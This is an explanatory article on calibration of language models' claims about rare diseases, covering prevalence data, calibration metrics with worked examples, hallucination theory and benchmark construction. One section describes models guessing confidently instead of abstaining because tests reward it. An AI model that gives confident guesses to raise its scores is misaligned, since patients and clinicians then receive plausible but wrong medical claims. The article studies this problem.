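# Calibrated uncertainty in language models' claims about rare diseases

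## What rare diseases are and how calibration is measured

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People ask these models about illness, and the answers tend to be equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so readers need another way to judge how far to trust each one. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Good calibration is harder to achieve for rare diseases because doctors have seen few patients with each of them and have written little about most.

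### How rare, and how many

The legal definition of a rare disease varies by jurisdiction. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people, Japan if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,500, and the United States if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. Rare Diseases International, a patient alliance, developed a common definition with the World Health Organization, which describes a rare disease as a condition with a specific pattern of signs, symptoms and findings that affects at most 1 in 2,000 people in any region of the world.

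The standard catalogue is Orphanet, which the French health research institute Inserm runs. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, by Orphanet staff (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026), counts 6,527 rare diseases in the July 2025 release. Lucano and colleagues attribute figures above 10,000 to merged databases that count a disease, its subtypes and the group it belongs to as separate items. Orphanet's own total would be 9,784 if counted that way. To be listed, a disease needs only two unrelated patients in the medical literature, or two from one family if the genetic cause is clear. Since 2020, Orphanet has added an average of 123 diseases and removed 44 each year.

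Orphanet groups diseases by point prevalence, the share of a population that has the disease at a given moment. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) shows how 3,585 diseases, excluding cancers, infections and poisonings, are distributed across these groups.

| Prevalence class | Patients in a country of 10 million | Share of the 3,585 diseases |
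| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 in 10,000 | 1,000–5,000 | 4% |
| 1–9 in 100,000 | 100–900 | 7% |
| 1–9 in 1,000,000 | 10–90 | 5% |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Fewer than 10 | 84.5% |

Ultra-rare means a prevalence below 1 in 100,000, which takes in the two lowest classes and about 89% of these diseases.

The 84.5% figure depends mostly on an assumption. For 2,840 of the diseases, or 79%, Orphanet had no prevalence figure, only reports of single patients or families, and Nguengang Wakap and colleagues assumed that all of them belonged in the lowest class. Only about 190 diseases were in that class because of a recorded figure. The assumption is reasonable, since a disease with a handful of published patients probably is very rare, but a disease that doctors often miss would also have few published patients. In *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, Malherbe, Odendaal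 and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on data from 2024 and got almost identical shares (79% and 84%), but they used the same database and method, so their result is not independent confirmation.

Although most rare diseases have hardly any patients, most people with a rare disease have one of the more common ones. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimate that about four fifths of these patients have one of the 149 diseases in the highest prevalence class, and more than 98% have one of the 390 diseases in the top two classes.

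### Slow diagnosis and a thin literature

In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 people across Europe who had a confirmed rare disease or cared for a relative with one. Diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from the first symptoms, but a minority of very long waits raised that average. Half the patients were diagnosed within about nine months, while a quarter waited five years or more. About 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, which included cases where doctors neglected symptoms or thought they were psychological.

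The European survey's figures are rough because it recruited largely through patient organisations and social media, and the analysis left out everyone still waiting for a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* provides a check, with data on 7,909 patients in southern Italy. Their mean delay was shorter than in the European survey, at 3.4 years, but 46% had waited more than a year, close to the 48% in the European survey who waited a year or longer.

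Doctors are slow to recognise these diseases partly because they have so little to read about them. In *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) counted publications and clinical trials for 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers. Half of the diseases had publications but no registered trial, and the median for that half was 54 publications. The median was 4,308 for the 129 diseases with an approved drug in Europe. Ardigò and colleagues used software to match papers to diseases, with an estimated error of up to 10–15%. A paper can also mention a disease without adding to what doctors know about it, so the median of 54 may overstate how much useful literature exists on a typical disease in that half.

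Much of this literature consists of case reports, which describe one patient, and case series, which describe several. Many of these diseases have too few patients for a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. *Use of Real-World Evidence in Health Technology Assessments* adds that giving a placebo to severely ill people is an ethical obstacle. The evidence for a treatment is therefore often a small or short trial, or a single-arm study, in which everybody gets the drug and there is no comparison group. Small randomized trials do take place, so *Integrating case reports into systematic reviews* overstates the problem when it calls randomized trials impossible in rare diseases. Ardigò and colleagues found at least one registered trial of some kind for 46% of the diseases they studied.

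### A gap in the model or a gap in the evidence

A model can be unsure about a rare disease for two reasons that have little to do with each other.

Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome is a disease that destroys red blood cells, lowers the platelet count and damages the kidneys. Orphanet defines it as a genetic disease due to dysregulation of the alternative complement pathway, which is part of the immune system. Because this mechanism is documented, a model that gets it wrong, or wavers between several answers, lacks information that any specialist could look up.

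Noonan syndrome is a genetic condition that can affect the heart and the lymphatic vessels. Some doctors have tried treating these complications with the cancer drug trametinib. *Trametinib as a targeted treatment in cardiac and lymphatic presentations* reviews the results and rates the evidence as low, because it comes mainly from single case reports without controls, and because doctors may be less likely to publish cases in which the drug failed. The reviewers offer suggestions rather than guidelines. Even if a model could reproduce every report word for word, the evidence would still be too weak to establish how well the drug works.

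Doctors, too, can be uncertain for two reasons. According to *How, why and when are delayed (back-up) antibiotic prescriptions used*, medical knowledge is always limited, and so is any individual doctor's mastery of it.

When the model lacks a documented fact, it should give a low confidence or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known. When the evidence is weak, it should describe that weakness, and it can be very confident in the description. "Only case reports support this use" is a claim that a reader can check, and it can deserve 95% confidence even though nobody knows whether the drug works. Certainty of evidence, which experts grade by how far the published studies support a claim, therefore has to stay separate from the model's confidence in its own answer. Every measure of calibration compares confidence with whether an answer is right, and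 nobody can yet judge that for the bare question "does trametinib work in Noonan syndrome?"

Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a die, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress the importance of this distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. On the usual view, as *Machine Learning* (2025) summarises it, more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Both medical examples are epistemic in this sense, because better training on existing papers could teach a model the cause of atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome, and a trial could show what trametinib does. The terms therefore don't capture the difference between the examples, which is whether the missing information is in existing papers or requires research that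 nobody has done.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the proportion of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. An example with ten answers is enough to show how to compute the usual measures and why one cannot replace another.

Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, and gives another five at 60% confidence and gets two right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first group (60% right against a stated 90%) and by 20 in the second (40% against 60%).

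Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, accₘ the share of that group that is right and confₘ its mean confidence. For the ten answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

On average, then, the stated confidence is 25 points away from the accuracy. The vertical bars remove the sign, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident. For example, a model that gives every answer at 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) take an ECE of 0.10 to mean confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, which does not necessarily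 follow.

ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 30%, and gets three right in each group, both gaps are 30 points and ECE is 0.30. If the analyst pools all ten, mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so ECE is zero. Chance also affects small groups more, which matters for diseases with only a few test cases. A perfectly calibrated model would get three or fewer of its five 90% answers right about 8% of the time, and two or fewer of its five 60% answers right about 32% of the time, so ten answers are weak evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

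The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers add up to

3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05

and dividing by ten gives 0.305. Lower is better. More than half of the total comes from just two answers, the confident errors, and this is the main attraction of the Brier score in medicine. It also has a handy benchmark. A model that attached 50% to every answer would score 0.25 whatever it got right, so the confidence figures in the example are worse than no information.

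AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, which match the three right answers at 90% with the three wrong answers at 60%. Confidence is tied in 12 pairs, 6 at each level, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 4. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC = (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing and well below a perfect 1.

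The table shows how much the measures can differ from one another when the confidence figures change but five answers stay right and five stay wrong. ECE is calculated here by grouping answers that have the same stated confidence.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worked example (90% and 60%) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| All right answers at 95%, all wrong ones at 90% | 0.475 | 0.406 | 1.00 |
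| All ten answers at 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The worked example with 90% changed to 60% and 60% to 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The model in the second row discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Anyone who took its "90%" at face value would be wrong every time, yet a rule that accepted only answers above 93% would let no error through. Such a rule is measured by coverage, the share of cases that still get an answer, and selective accuracy, the accuracy on those cases. The model that gives 50% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. The last row repairs the worked example by giving the same two groups new confidence labels. This brings ECE to zero and improves the Brier score, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does not change.

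A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Boie and colleagues put 2,000 medical questions to each of six models from 2024 and 2025, then asked in a second prompt for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 was right more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but had the larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.060). Averaged over the models, ECE was also lower for questions about skin (0.041) than for social and preventive medicine (0.141). Those models are no longer current, and Boie and colleagues did not control for how hard the questions were, so the differences between fields may partly reflect difficulty. Still, ECE differed threefold between specialties, so a figure for medicine as a whole may not hold for rare diseases, which were not among the twenty fields.

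### What counts as a right answer

Multiple-choice questions, the format that Boie and colleagues used, are the easiest to score because each has an answer key. They are somewhat less realistic, because patients don't come with a list of options, and a model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Diagnosis from a list of findings is closer to clinical practice. The findings are usually terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of bodily abnormalities and clinical observations. *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development* reports that it held 16,601 terms in late 2022. Given a case such as "hemolytic anemia, thrombocytopenia, acute kidney injury", the model returns a ranked list of diseases. The main result is usually recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis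 is ranked first.

In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) let each model name up to 20 diseases and translated the names into Orphanet codes. They scored the results twice, once for exact matches and once with credit for naming the broader category to which the disease belongs. The same answer can be wrong under the first rule but right under the second, so a calibration figure means little unless it is reported with the matching rule.

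The form of the input matters even more. In its developers' tests on 4,306 hospital cases, RareSeek-R1 had a recall@1 of 68% when it received the full written record and 19% when it received only the findings. Part of that drop occurred because a list of findings leaves out information such as imaging, family history and response to treatment. Errors by the software that extracted the findings from the records may also have contributed. The same model reached 39% on RareBench, a public collection of 1,197 cases with curated findings, though the patients were different. Phenopacket Store, another large collection, has 5,213 structured records with findings, genetic variants and reference diagnoses.

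Chatbots give patients free-text answers, which are the hardest kind to score. *An Underexplored Frontier* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found 12 studies, up to March 2026, of language models that inform or advise people with rare diseases. All of them tested a version of ChatGPT, most used prepared sets of questions, and eight judged whether the answers were accurate. But one reply about a rare disease may name the cause, the inheritance pattern, two treatments and the outlook, and only some of these claims may be right. The scorer has to decide whether to score the whole reply or each claim, and the choice changes what a well-calibrated number would be. If a reply contains ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

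## Why models make confident errors about rarely documented diseases

Both main stages of training a language model can contribute to confident errors about rare diseases. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text, which may mention a particular fact about a rare disease only once or not at all. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions and follow instructions, which can reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

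### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument that a model that imitates text well will produce some plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if everything in its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that are asked questions and can give answers such as "I don't know".

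Suppose a training text contains ten statements, each naming a disease and the gene responsible for it. Five are about disease A, three about disease B, and one each about diseases C and D, so two of the ten are about a disease that appears only once. An estimator dating back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, as the chance that the next statement will be about a disease that has not yet appeared. Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but the method becomes accurate with large numbers of them.

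If someone asks about a disease missing from the text, the model has no information about its gene, and a guess among the roughly 20,000 human genes is almost certain to be wrong. A model that imitates the text will usually name a gene anyway, because the text's statements about disease genes nearly always name one. Its error rate should therefore be at least about 20%. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how much the text has left out, though the model may get those facts right.

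Kalai and colleagues call the share of training statements that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data the singleton rate, written s below. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ is the model's miscalibration. Calibration here refers to how likely the model is to produce a given text, not the confidence it states. To find δ, one takes all the statements to which the model assigns more than a certain probability and compares how often they occur in its output and in real text. Pretraining pushes that difference towards zero. A model with a δ of zero could still claim to be 95% sure of answers that are mostly wrong, so the bound applies to the model's error rate, not its ECE.

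For a numerical example, take 100 million statements about diseases and their genes, of which 20 million answer a question that appears only once. Then s is 0.20. With about 20,000 wrong genes for each disease, 2/E is 0.0001. The term with N comes to (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If δ is zero, then

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0001 − 0.015 ≈ 0.185

so the model gets at least 18.5% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% here, so the minimum is close to the best that anyone could prove.

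The result depends heavily on N. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the correction for N is 0.90, which is larger than s, so the formula gives no minimum. The formula is therefore useful for a large class of facts across the whole web, but not for a few thousand papers about one group of diseases. It also gives no minimum for questions with few possible answers. If a question has four possible answers, three of them wrong, 2/E is 0.67, which again exceeds s.

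The 18.5% is also an average that weights questions by how often they appear in the training text, where common diseases dominate. People who ask only about rare diseases will more often ask about facts missing from that text, so the model's error rate on their questions could be much higher.

### What the argument leaves out

The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that each question has one right answer besides "I don't know", and that no pattern links the answers to one another. Errors in real training text would probably raise the error rate. Medicine also has many patterns, which would lower the rate. For example, a model with no text on a disease may still infer some of its symptoms from a related disease that affects the same enzyme. The proof fits arbitrary details best, such as which gene is responsible or when doctors first described the disease.

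Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training text. Orphanet generally lists a disease only after reports of two unrelated patients, and databases then repeat the basic facts, so those facts probably appear more than once. When a model gets a well-documented mechanism wrong, the error must have another cause, perhaps that the model is too small to retain everything in its training text. Both works are theoretical and neither gives a singleton rate for medical text, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors about rare diseases are unavoidable.

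The bound also does not apply to every finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The bound would not rule this out, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in the program's output than in real text, making its δ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

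It is less clear how this applies to models that search for documents. Kalai and colleagues state that their general analysis includes such models, but their formula sets a limit on what a model can work out from N training statements, and a search can find a paper that was not among them. Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database of facts.

Models could avoid these errors by abstaining more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that they don't because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of naming the right gene therefore scores 0.05 on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The same incentive applies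 to a model that has searched and found nothing.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises expected scores on these tests, but not how much of actual models' overconfidence comes from them. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which both works reproduce, are some evidence that post-training contributes to overconfidence. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

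### Accuracy and the number of training documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered trivia questions correctly more often when more pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Accuracy on the affected questions fell when models were trained without some of those documents, which makes a causal link much more plausible than the correlation alone would. The questions covered general knowledge and the models are now old, so the study is evidence that scarce training text lowers accuracy, but not evidence of current error rates in medicine.

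Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the extreme case of terms that appear in no documents. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, they recombined parts of real terms into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and kept only those absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to abstain 33% of the time when asked what a term meant and 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. After comparing invented terms with real ones, Jung and Gonen concluded that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones, on which models hallucinate more.

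Llama 3.1-8B hallucinated in 7% of its responses and Gemma 3-12B in 73%, although the terms were missing from the reference collection in both cases. A lack of documents explains why a model can't answer correctly, but whether it makes up an answer seems to depend a great deal on the model.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the main symptoms and causal genes of 10,892 rare-disease entries in Orphanet. They compared the models' symptom lists with expert-curated lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms two lists share divided by the number of distinct terms across both. Two lists of 15 terms with three in common would score 3/27, or 0.11. The median score was below 0.10 for every model.

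Exact overlap understates what the models know, because "seizure" gets no credit where the curated list has "absence seizure", and the curated lists may be incomplete. On a measure that gives credit for related terms, the commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, scored about 0.55 out of 1. They also recalled over 60% of the known genes. When Groza and colleagues put the models' symptom lists into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient, LIRICAL performed almost as well as it did with the curated lists. So the models had learned a useful outline of many diseases but often missed the exact details. Their answers can therefore look plausible to anyone who doesn't check those details.

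### Accuracy by prevalence

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accuracy changes as diseases become rarer. It sampled 2,000 patients from Phenopacket Store, which by then held 10,374 records covering 780 diseases. Each language model received a list of each patient's findings and returned up to five ranked diagnoses, with a confidence for each. Software then matched the disease names to entries in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases.

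Jiang and colleagues grouped the patients by the Orphanet prevalence of their disease. The ultra-rare group had 939 patients. The less rare group consisted of patients whose disease affects at least 1 in 100,000 people. Orphanet had a prevalence class for only 372 of the 780 diseases, so patients with the other diseases went into a separate group.

Jiang and colleagues compared language models of several sizes with two programs that are not language models. One is a phenotype retriever they wrote, which compares the patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. The other is Exomiser, a tool already in clinical use, which they ran without its usual genetic data. The table shows recall@1 for each system.

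| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven small open models | 33–41% | 1.4–4.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, also small and open | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser (ranks genes, not diseases) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

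Most of the small models were nearly as accurate as the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the less rare diseases, but even the best of them was right less than a third as often on the ultra-rare ones. Medical training made little difference. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, was slightly less accurate on ultra-rare diseases than the general model (3.6% against 4.6%). The models' stated confidence did not fall enough to match their lower accuracy, so they remained badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases.

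The decline does not depend on where Jiang and colleagues drew the line between groups. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, was right for 46% of patients whose disease affects 1–9 people in 100,000, 18% at 1–9 in a million, and 0.4% below one in a million. The phenotype retriever's accuracy fell only from 34% to 27% and then 25% over the same three classes.

The name-matching software doesn't explain most of the drop either, although it recognised fewer alternative names for ultra-rare diseases (40%) than for less rare ones (50%). Even if every name it failed to recognise had been a correct diagnosis, the best small model would have reached only about 12%. It matters more that a few well-known diseases dominate the less rare group. Averaging by disease instead of by patient reduces the small models' drop from roughly 9–25-fold to about 2–6-fold.

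The results at the top of the table are less certain than their exact percentages make them look. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned an answer for only 849 of the 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, and the missing cases were harder than average. Among patients for whom it returned an answer both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points, about half the difference in the table. The retriever's lead over the three DeepSeek configurations is also too small to rule out chance, and the retriever's accuracy could be as low as 5.2% under a stricter control for overlap between the patient records and its disease profiles.

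All three configurations come from one developer, so they are a poor guide to what other leading models of late 2026 can do. The jump from under 5% to over 15% still shows that failure on ultra-rare diseases is not inherent to language models.

Receiving only a list of findings probably lowered every language model's accuracy, as it had RareSeek-R1's. The choice of cases also affects whether language models or older programs do better. Yang and colleagues measured 35% for GPT-5 and 23% for Exomiser on RareBench. But Reese, Chimirri and colleagues found that traditional tools were more accurate than language models on 5,213 published cases (*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...*, 2026).

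### Few patients or few papers

A disease with few patients usually has few papers too, so models could be less reliable on rarer diseases because there is less training text about them. But prevalence and the amount of text don't always match. Progeria, which makes children appear to age prematurely, affects fewer than one person in a million but is famous, while some more common conditions attract little research. If reliability depends on the amount of text, a model might be fairly reliable on progeria and unreliable on a neglected disease with a hundred times as many patients.

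RareArena, a test collection that Chen and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, suggests that models' accuracy depends on how much has been written about a disease. Its cases come from reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and cover 4,597 diseases by the count in *DxDirector*. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes one part with 49,760 cases that stop before any diagnostic test and another with 22,901 that stop just before the final diagnosis. According to Jiang and colleagues, the RareArena team found that accuracy varied with how often PubMed, the main index of medical literature, mentioned a disease, but did not decline with lower Orphanet prevalence.

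Jiang and colleagues object that this way of collecting cases weakens the link between a disease's prevalence and the amount of text about it. Every RareArena patient appears in a published report, and models probably trained on much of the same literature. An ultra-rare disease can enter the collection only if someone has written about it, and a widely published disease can contribute many cases even if few patients have it. The collection largely lacks the diseases with the least text, where a decline would be easiest to see.

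They then tried to control for the amount of text about each disease. They could not see the models' training data, so they used the number of patients with each disease in Phenopacket Store as a stand-in for how much attention it had received. When they compared only diseases with the same number of patients there, the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases was 15.1 percentage points, against 15.9 without the adjustment. When they instead paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one that had a similar count, the gap was 16.9 points. The gap persisted in all seven models they checked.

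This is weak evidence that prevalence matters even when attention is equal, because the number of records is a poor stand-in for attention. One paper describing 40 patients adds 40 records to the store but only one document to a training collection. A disease may also have thousands of papers and hardly any records because nobody has converted its cases to the right format. If the record count tracks training text poorly, adjusting for it will leave most of the gap in place even if differences in text explain the whole gap. The pairing also produced only 13 pairs. Jiang and colleagues accept that they have not identified an effect of prevalence independent of text.

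Jiang and colleagues also argue that the models failed to use the evidence they were given, rather than lacking text about the diseases. The phenotype retriever received the same findings as the language models and did much better than the small ones on ultra-rare diseases, so the findings must contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. This doesn't quite rule out the text explanation, because the retriever also had a curated profile of every disease. A language model that had never encountered such a profile would fail on the same findings for lack of text.

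Prevalence also seems unlikely to affect a model directly, since a model encounters diseases only through text. If it has a separate effect, that effect presumably comes from features of the text that a simple count misses, such as how many independent authors describe the disease or how consistently they name it. Testing this would require a model with public training data, such as OLMo-7B. Jung and Gonen searched its training collection, Dolma, to check that their invented terms were absent. A similar search could count the documents that mention each disease together with its main findings. Researchers could then compare common and ultra-rare diseases that have equal counts, and equally prevalent diseases that have very different counts.

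## How to build a test set of rare-disease questions

Measuring a model's errors on rare diseases requires a set of questions with known answers. How researchers build that set can affect the result more than their choice of model. For example, the phenotype retriever's recall@1 on ultra-rare diseases is 49%, 26% or 5%, depending on how strictly its developers remove overlap between the test patients and the reference data.

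### Where the cases come from

Most public test cases describe patients from published reports. Phenopacket Store, the source of the accuracy figures by prevalence, uses only papers that list findings for each patient, because individual cases cannot be recovered from a total such as "7 of 12 had scoliosis" (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024, *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets*). Every patient has a genetic diagnosis and a variant reported as the cause, so the collection does not cover diseases without a known genetic cause. The average record lists about eight findings that were present and twelve that were absent. The records leave out treatments and numerical measurements, so they can test diagnosis but not advice about treatment.

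RareBench also uses lists of findings, but its patients come from several cohorts. One of them, RAMEDIS, has 624 patients with 74 inherited metabolic diseases. Three of the cohorts come from groups with no connection to Phenopacket Store, so RareBench is a useful check on results from that larger collection. *RareAlert* (2026) uses the name RareBench for a different collection of 158,666 cases, most of which do not involve rare diseases.

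RareArena keeps the free text of case reports, which is closer to what people type into a chatbot. *MMRareBench* (2026) adds medical images and includes questions about treatment and further examinations as well as diagnosis.

Doctors tend to publish cases that are unusual or instructive, so published cases may differ from those on an ordinary ward. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead started with the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. These 145 patients averaged 128 findings each, many of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease. The best of five open models ranked the right disease first only about 20% of the time.

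RarelensBench covers both rare and other diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, assembled it from published case reports and hospital records.

| Collection | Size | Form of the cases | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phenopacket Store | 10,374 patients, 780 diseases | Lists of findings | Genetic diseases only |
| RareBench | 1,197 patients | Lists of findings | Some cohorts are very small |
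| RareArena | 49,760 cases before testing, 22,901 before the final diagnosis | Free text | Only published patients |
| MIMIC-RD | 145 patients, 120 diseases | Findings from hospital notes | Too small for most calibration measures |
| RarelensBench | 42,836 rare and 114,689 other cases | Records divided by visit | Rare and other cases may come from different sources |

Of these collections, only MMRareBench and RarelensBench test more than diagnosis. To cover questions that patients ask, such as how a disease is inherited, researchers can start from a curated database. Groza and colleagues did this when they asked models about the symptoms and genes of diseases listed in Orphanet.

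### Deciding on the right answer

A confirmed genetic diagnosis is the most reliable reference answer, but many hospital patients don't have one. Billing codes are a poor substitute. Wu, Sun and Cross (2025) report in *RDMA* that more than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent in the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for their records, so a test set built from those codes would miss many rare diseases.

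Labels taken from the text of hospital notes can also be wrong. Wu, Sun and Cross had people recheck an existing set of 117 notes. Some labels gave "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a brain disorder, when it stood for neutral protamine Hagedorn, a type of insulin. The recheck cut the number of distinct rare diseases from 192 to 120. A second recheck, in which software flagged doubtful labels for reviewers, ended with 135, partly because it found diseases the first reviewers had overlooked.

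For MIMIC-RD, at least three of four medical students had to agree that a note described the patient as having a rare disease. Their agreement confirms what the hospital's doctors wrote, but the doctors could still have misdiagnosed the patient.

Expert grading of free-text answers can be unreliable. Reese and colleagues, in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, cite an earlier test on 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which two scorers gave the same score only 66% of the time. With that much disagreement, a model's measured accuracy and calibration could both depend heavily on who grades its answers.

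Reese and colleagues used software to match each disease name to an identifier in Mondo, a catalogue that links disease names across databases. The software first looked for an exact name or synonym, then for the closest match. The researchers also accepted some broader names, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" when the patient had geleophysic dysplasia 2, because the models had no genetic data to identify the subtype. Asking models for identifiers directly would be simpler, but Wu, Sun and Cross found that models often invent them.

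Matching errors can look like poor calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and 50 are right, as they should be if it is calibrated. If the matching software fails to recognise one in five of the right answers, the testers count only 40, and the model appears overconfident by 10 percentage points. If the software misses more names for ultra-rare diseases, calibration will also seem to get worse with rarity, even if it doesn't.

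The software that Jiang and colleagues used recognised a smaller share of alternative names for ultra-rare diseases than for others, about 40% against 50%. They tested it on 6,776 names from Orphanet and left out those already on the software's list, which it would match perfectly. The figures therefore cover only names not on the list, and the software probably recognises a much higher share of all correct answers.

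A second paper from the same group, *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Two clinical experts reviewed a random sample of 190 disease names that similar software had failed to match. They attributed about 23% of the failures to the software and about half to the models, which had given invalid or invented names. Correcting the software's mistakes did not turn any wrong first diagnosis into a right one.

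Looser matching, however, can link names to the wrong disease. When Jiang and colleagues tried ignoring word order and words such as "syndrome" and "type", a single simplified name covered 108 unrelated diseases, so they had to discard every name that fitted more than one disease. Nobody has yet checked how often their software links a name to the wrong disease, so a sample of the accepted matches needs expert review too.

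### When the answer is already in the reference data

Suppose a paper describes a child with an ultra-rare disease. Curators enter the child's findings in Phenopacket Store as a test case and also add them to the disease's profile in the Human Phenotype Ontology's annotation database, which diagnostic programs consult. A program that compares the child's findings with this profile is partly comparing them with a copy of themselves. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the system under test.

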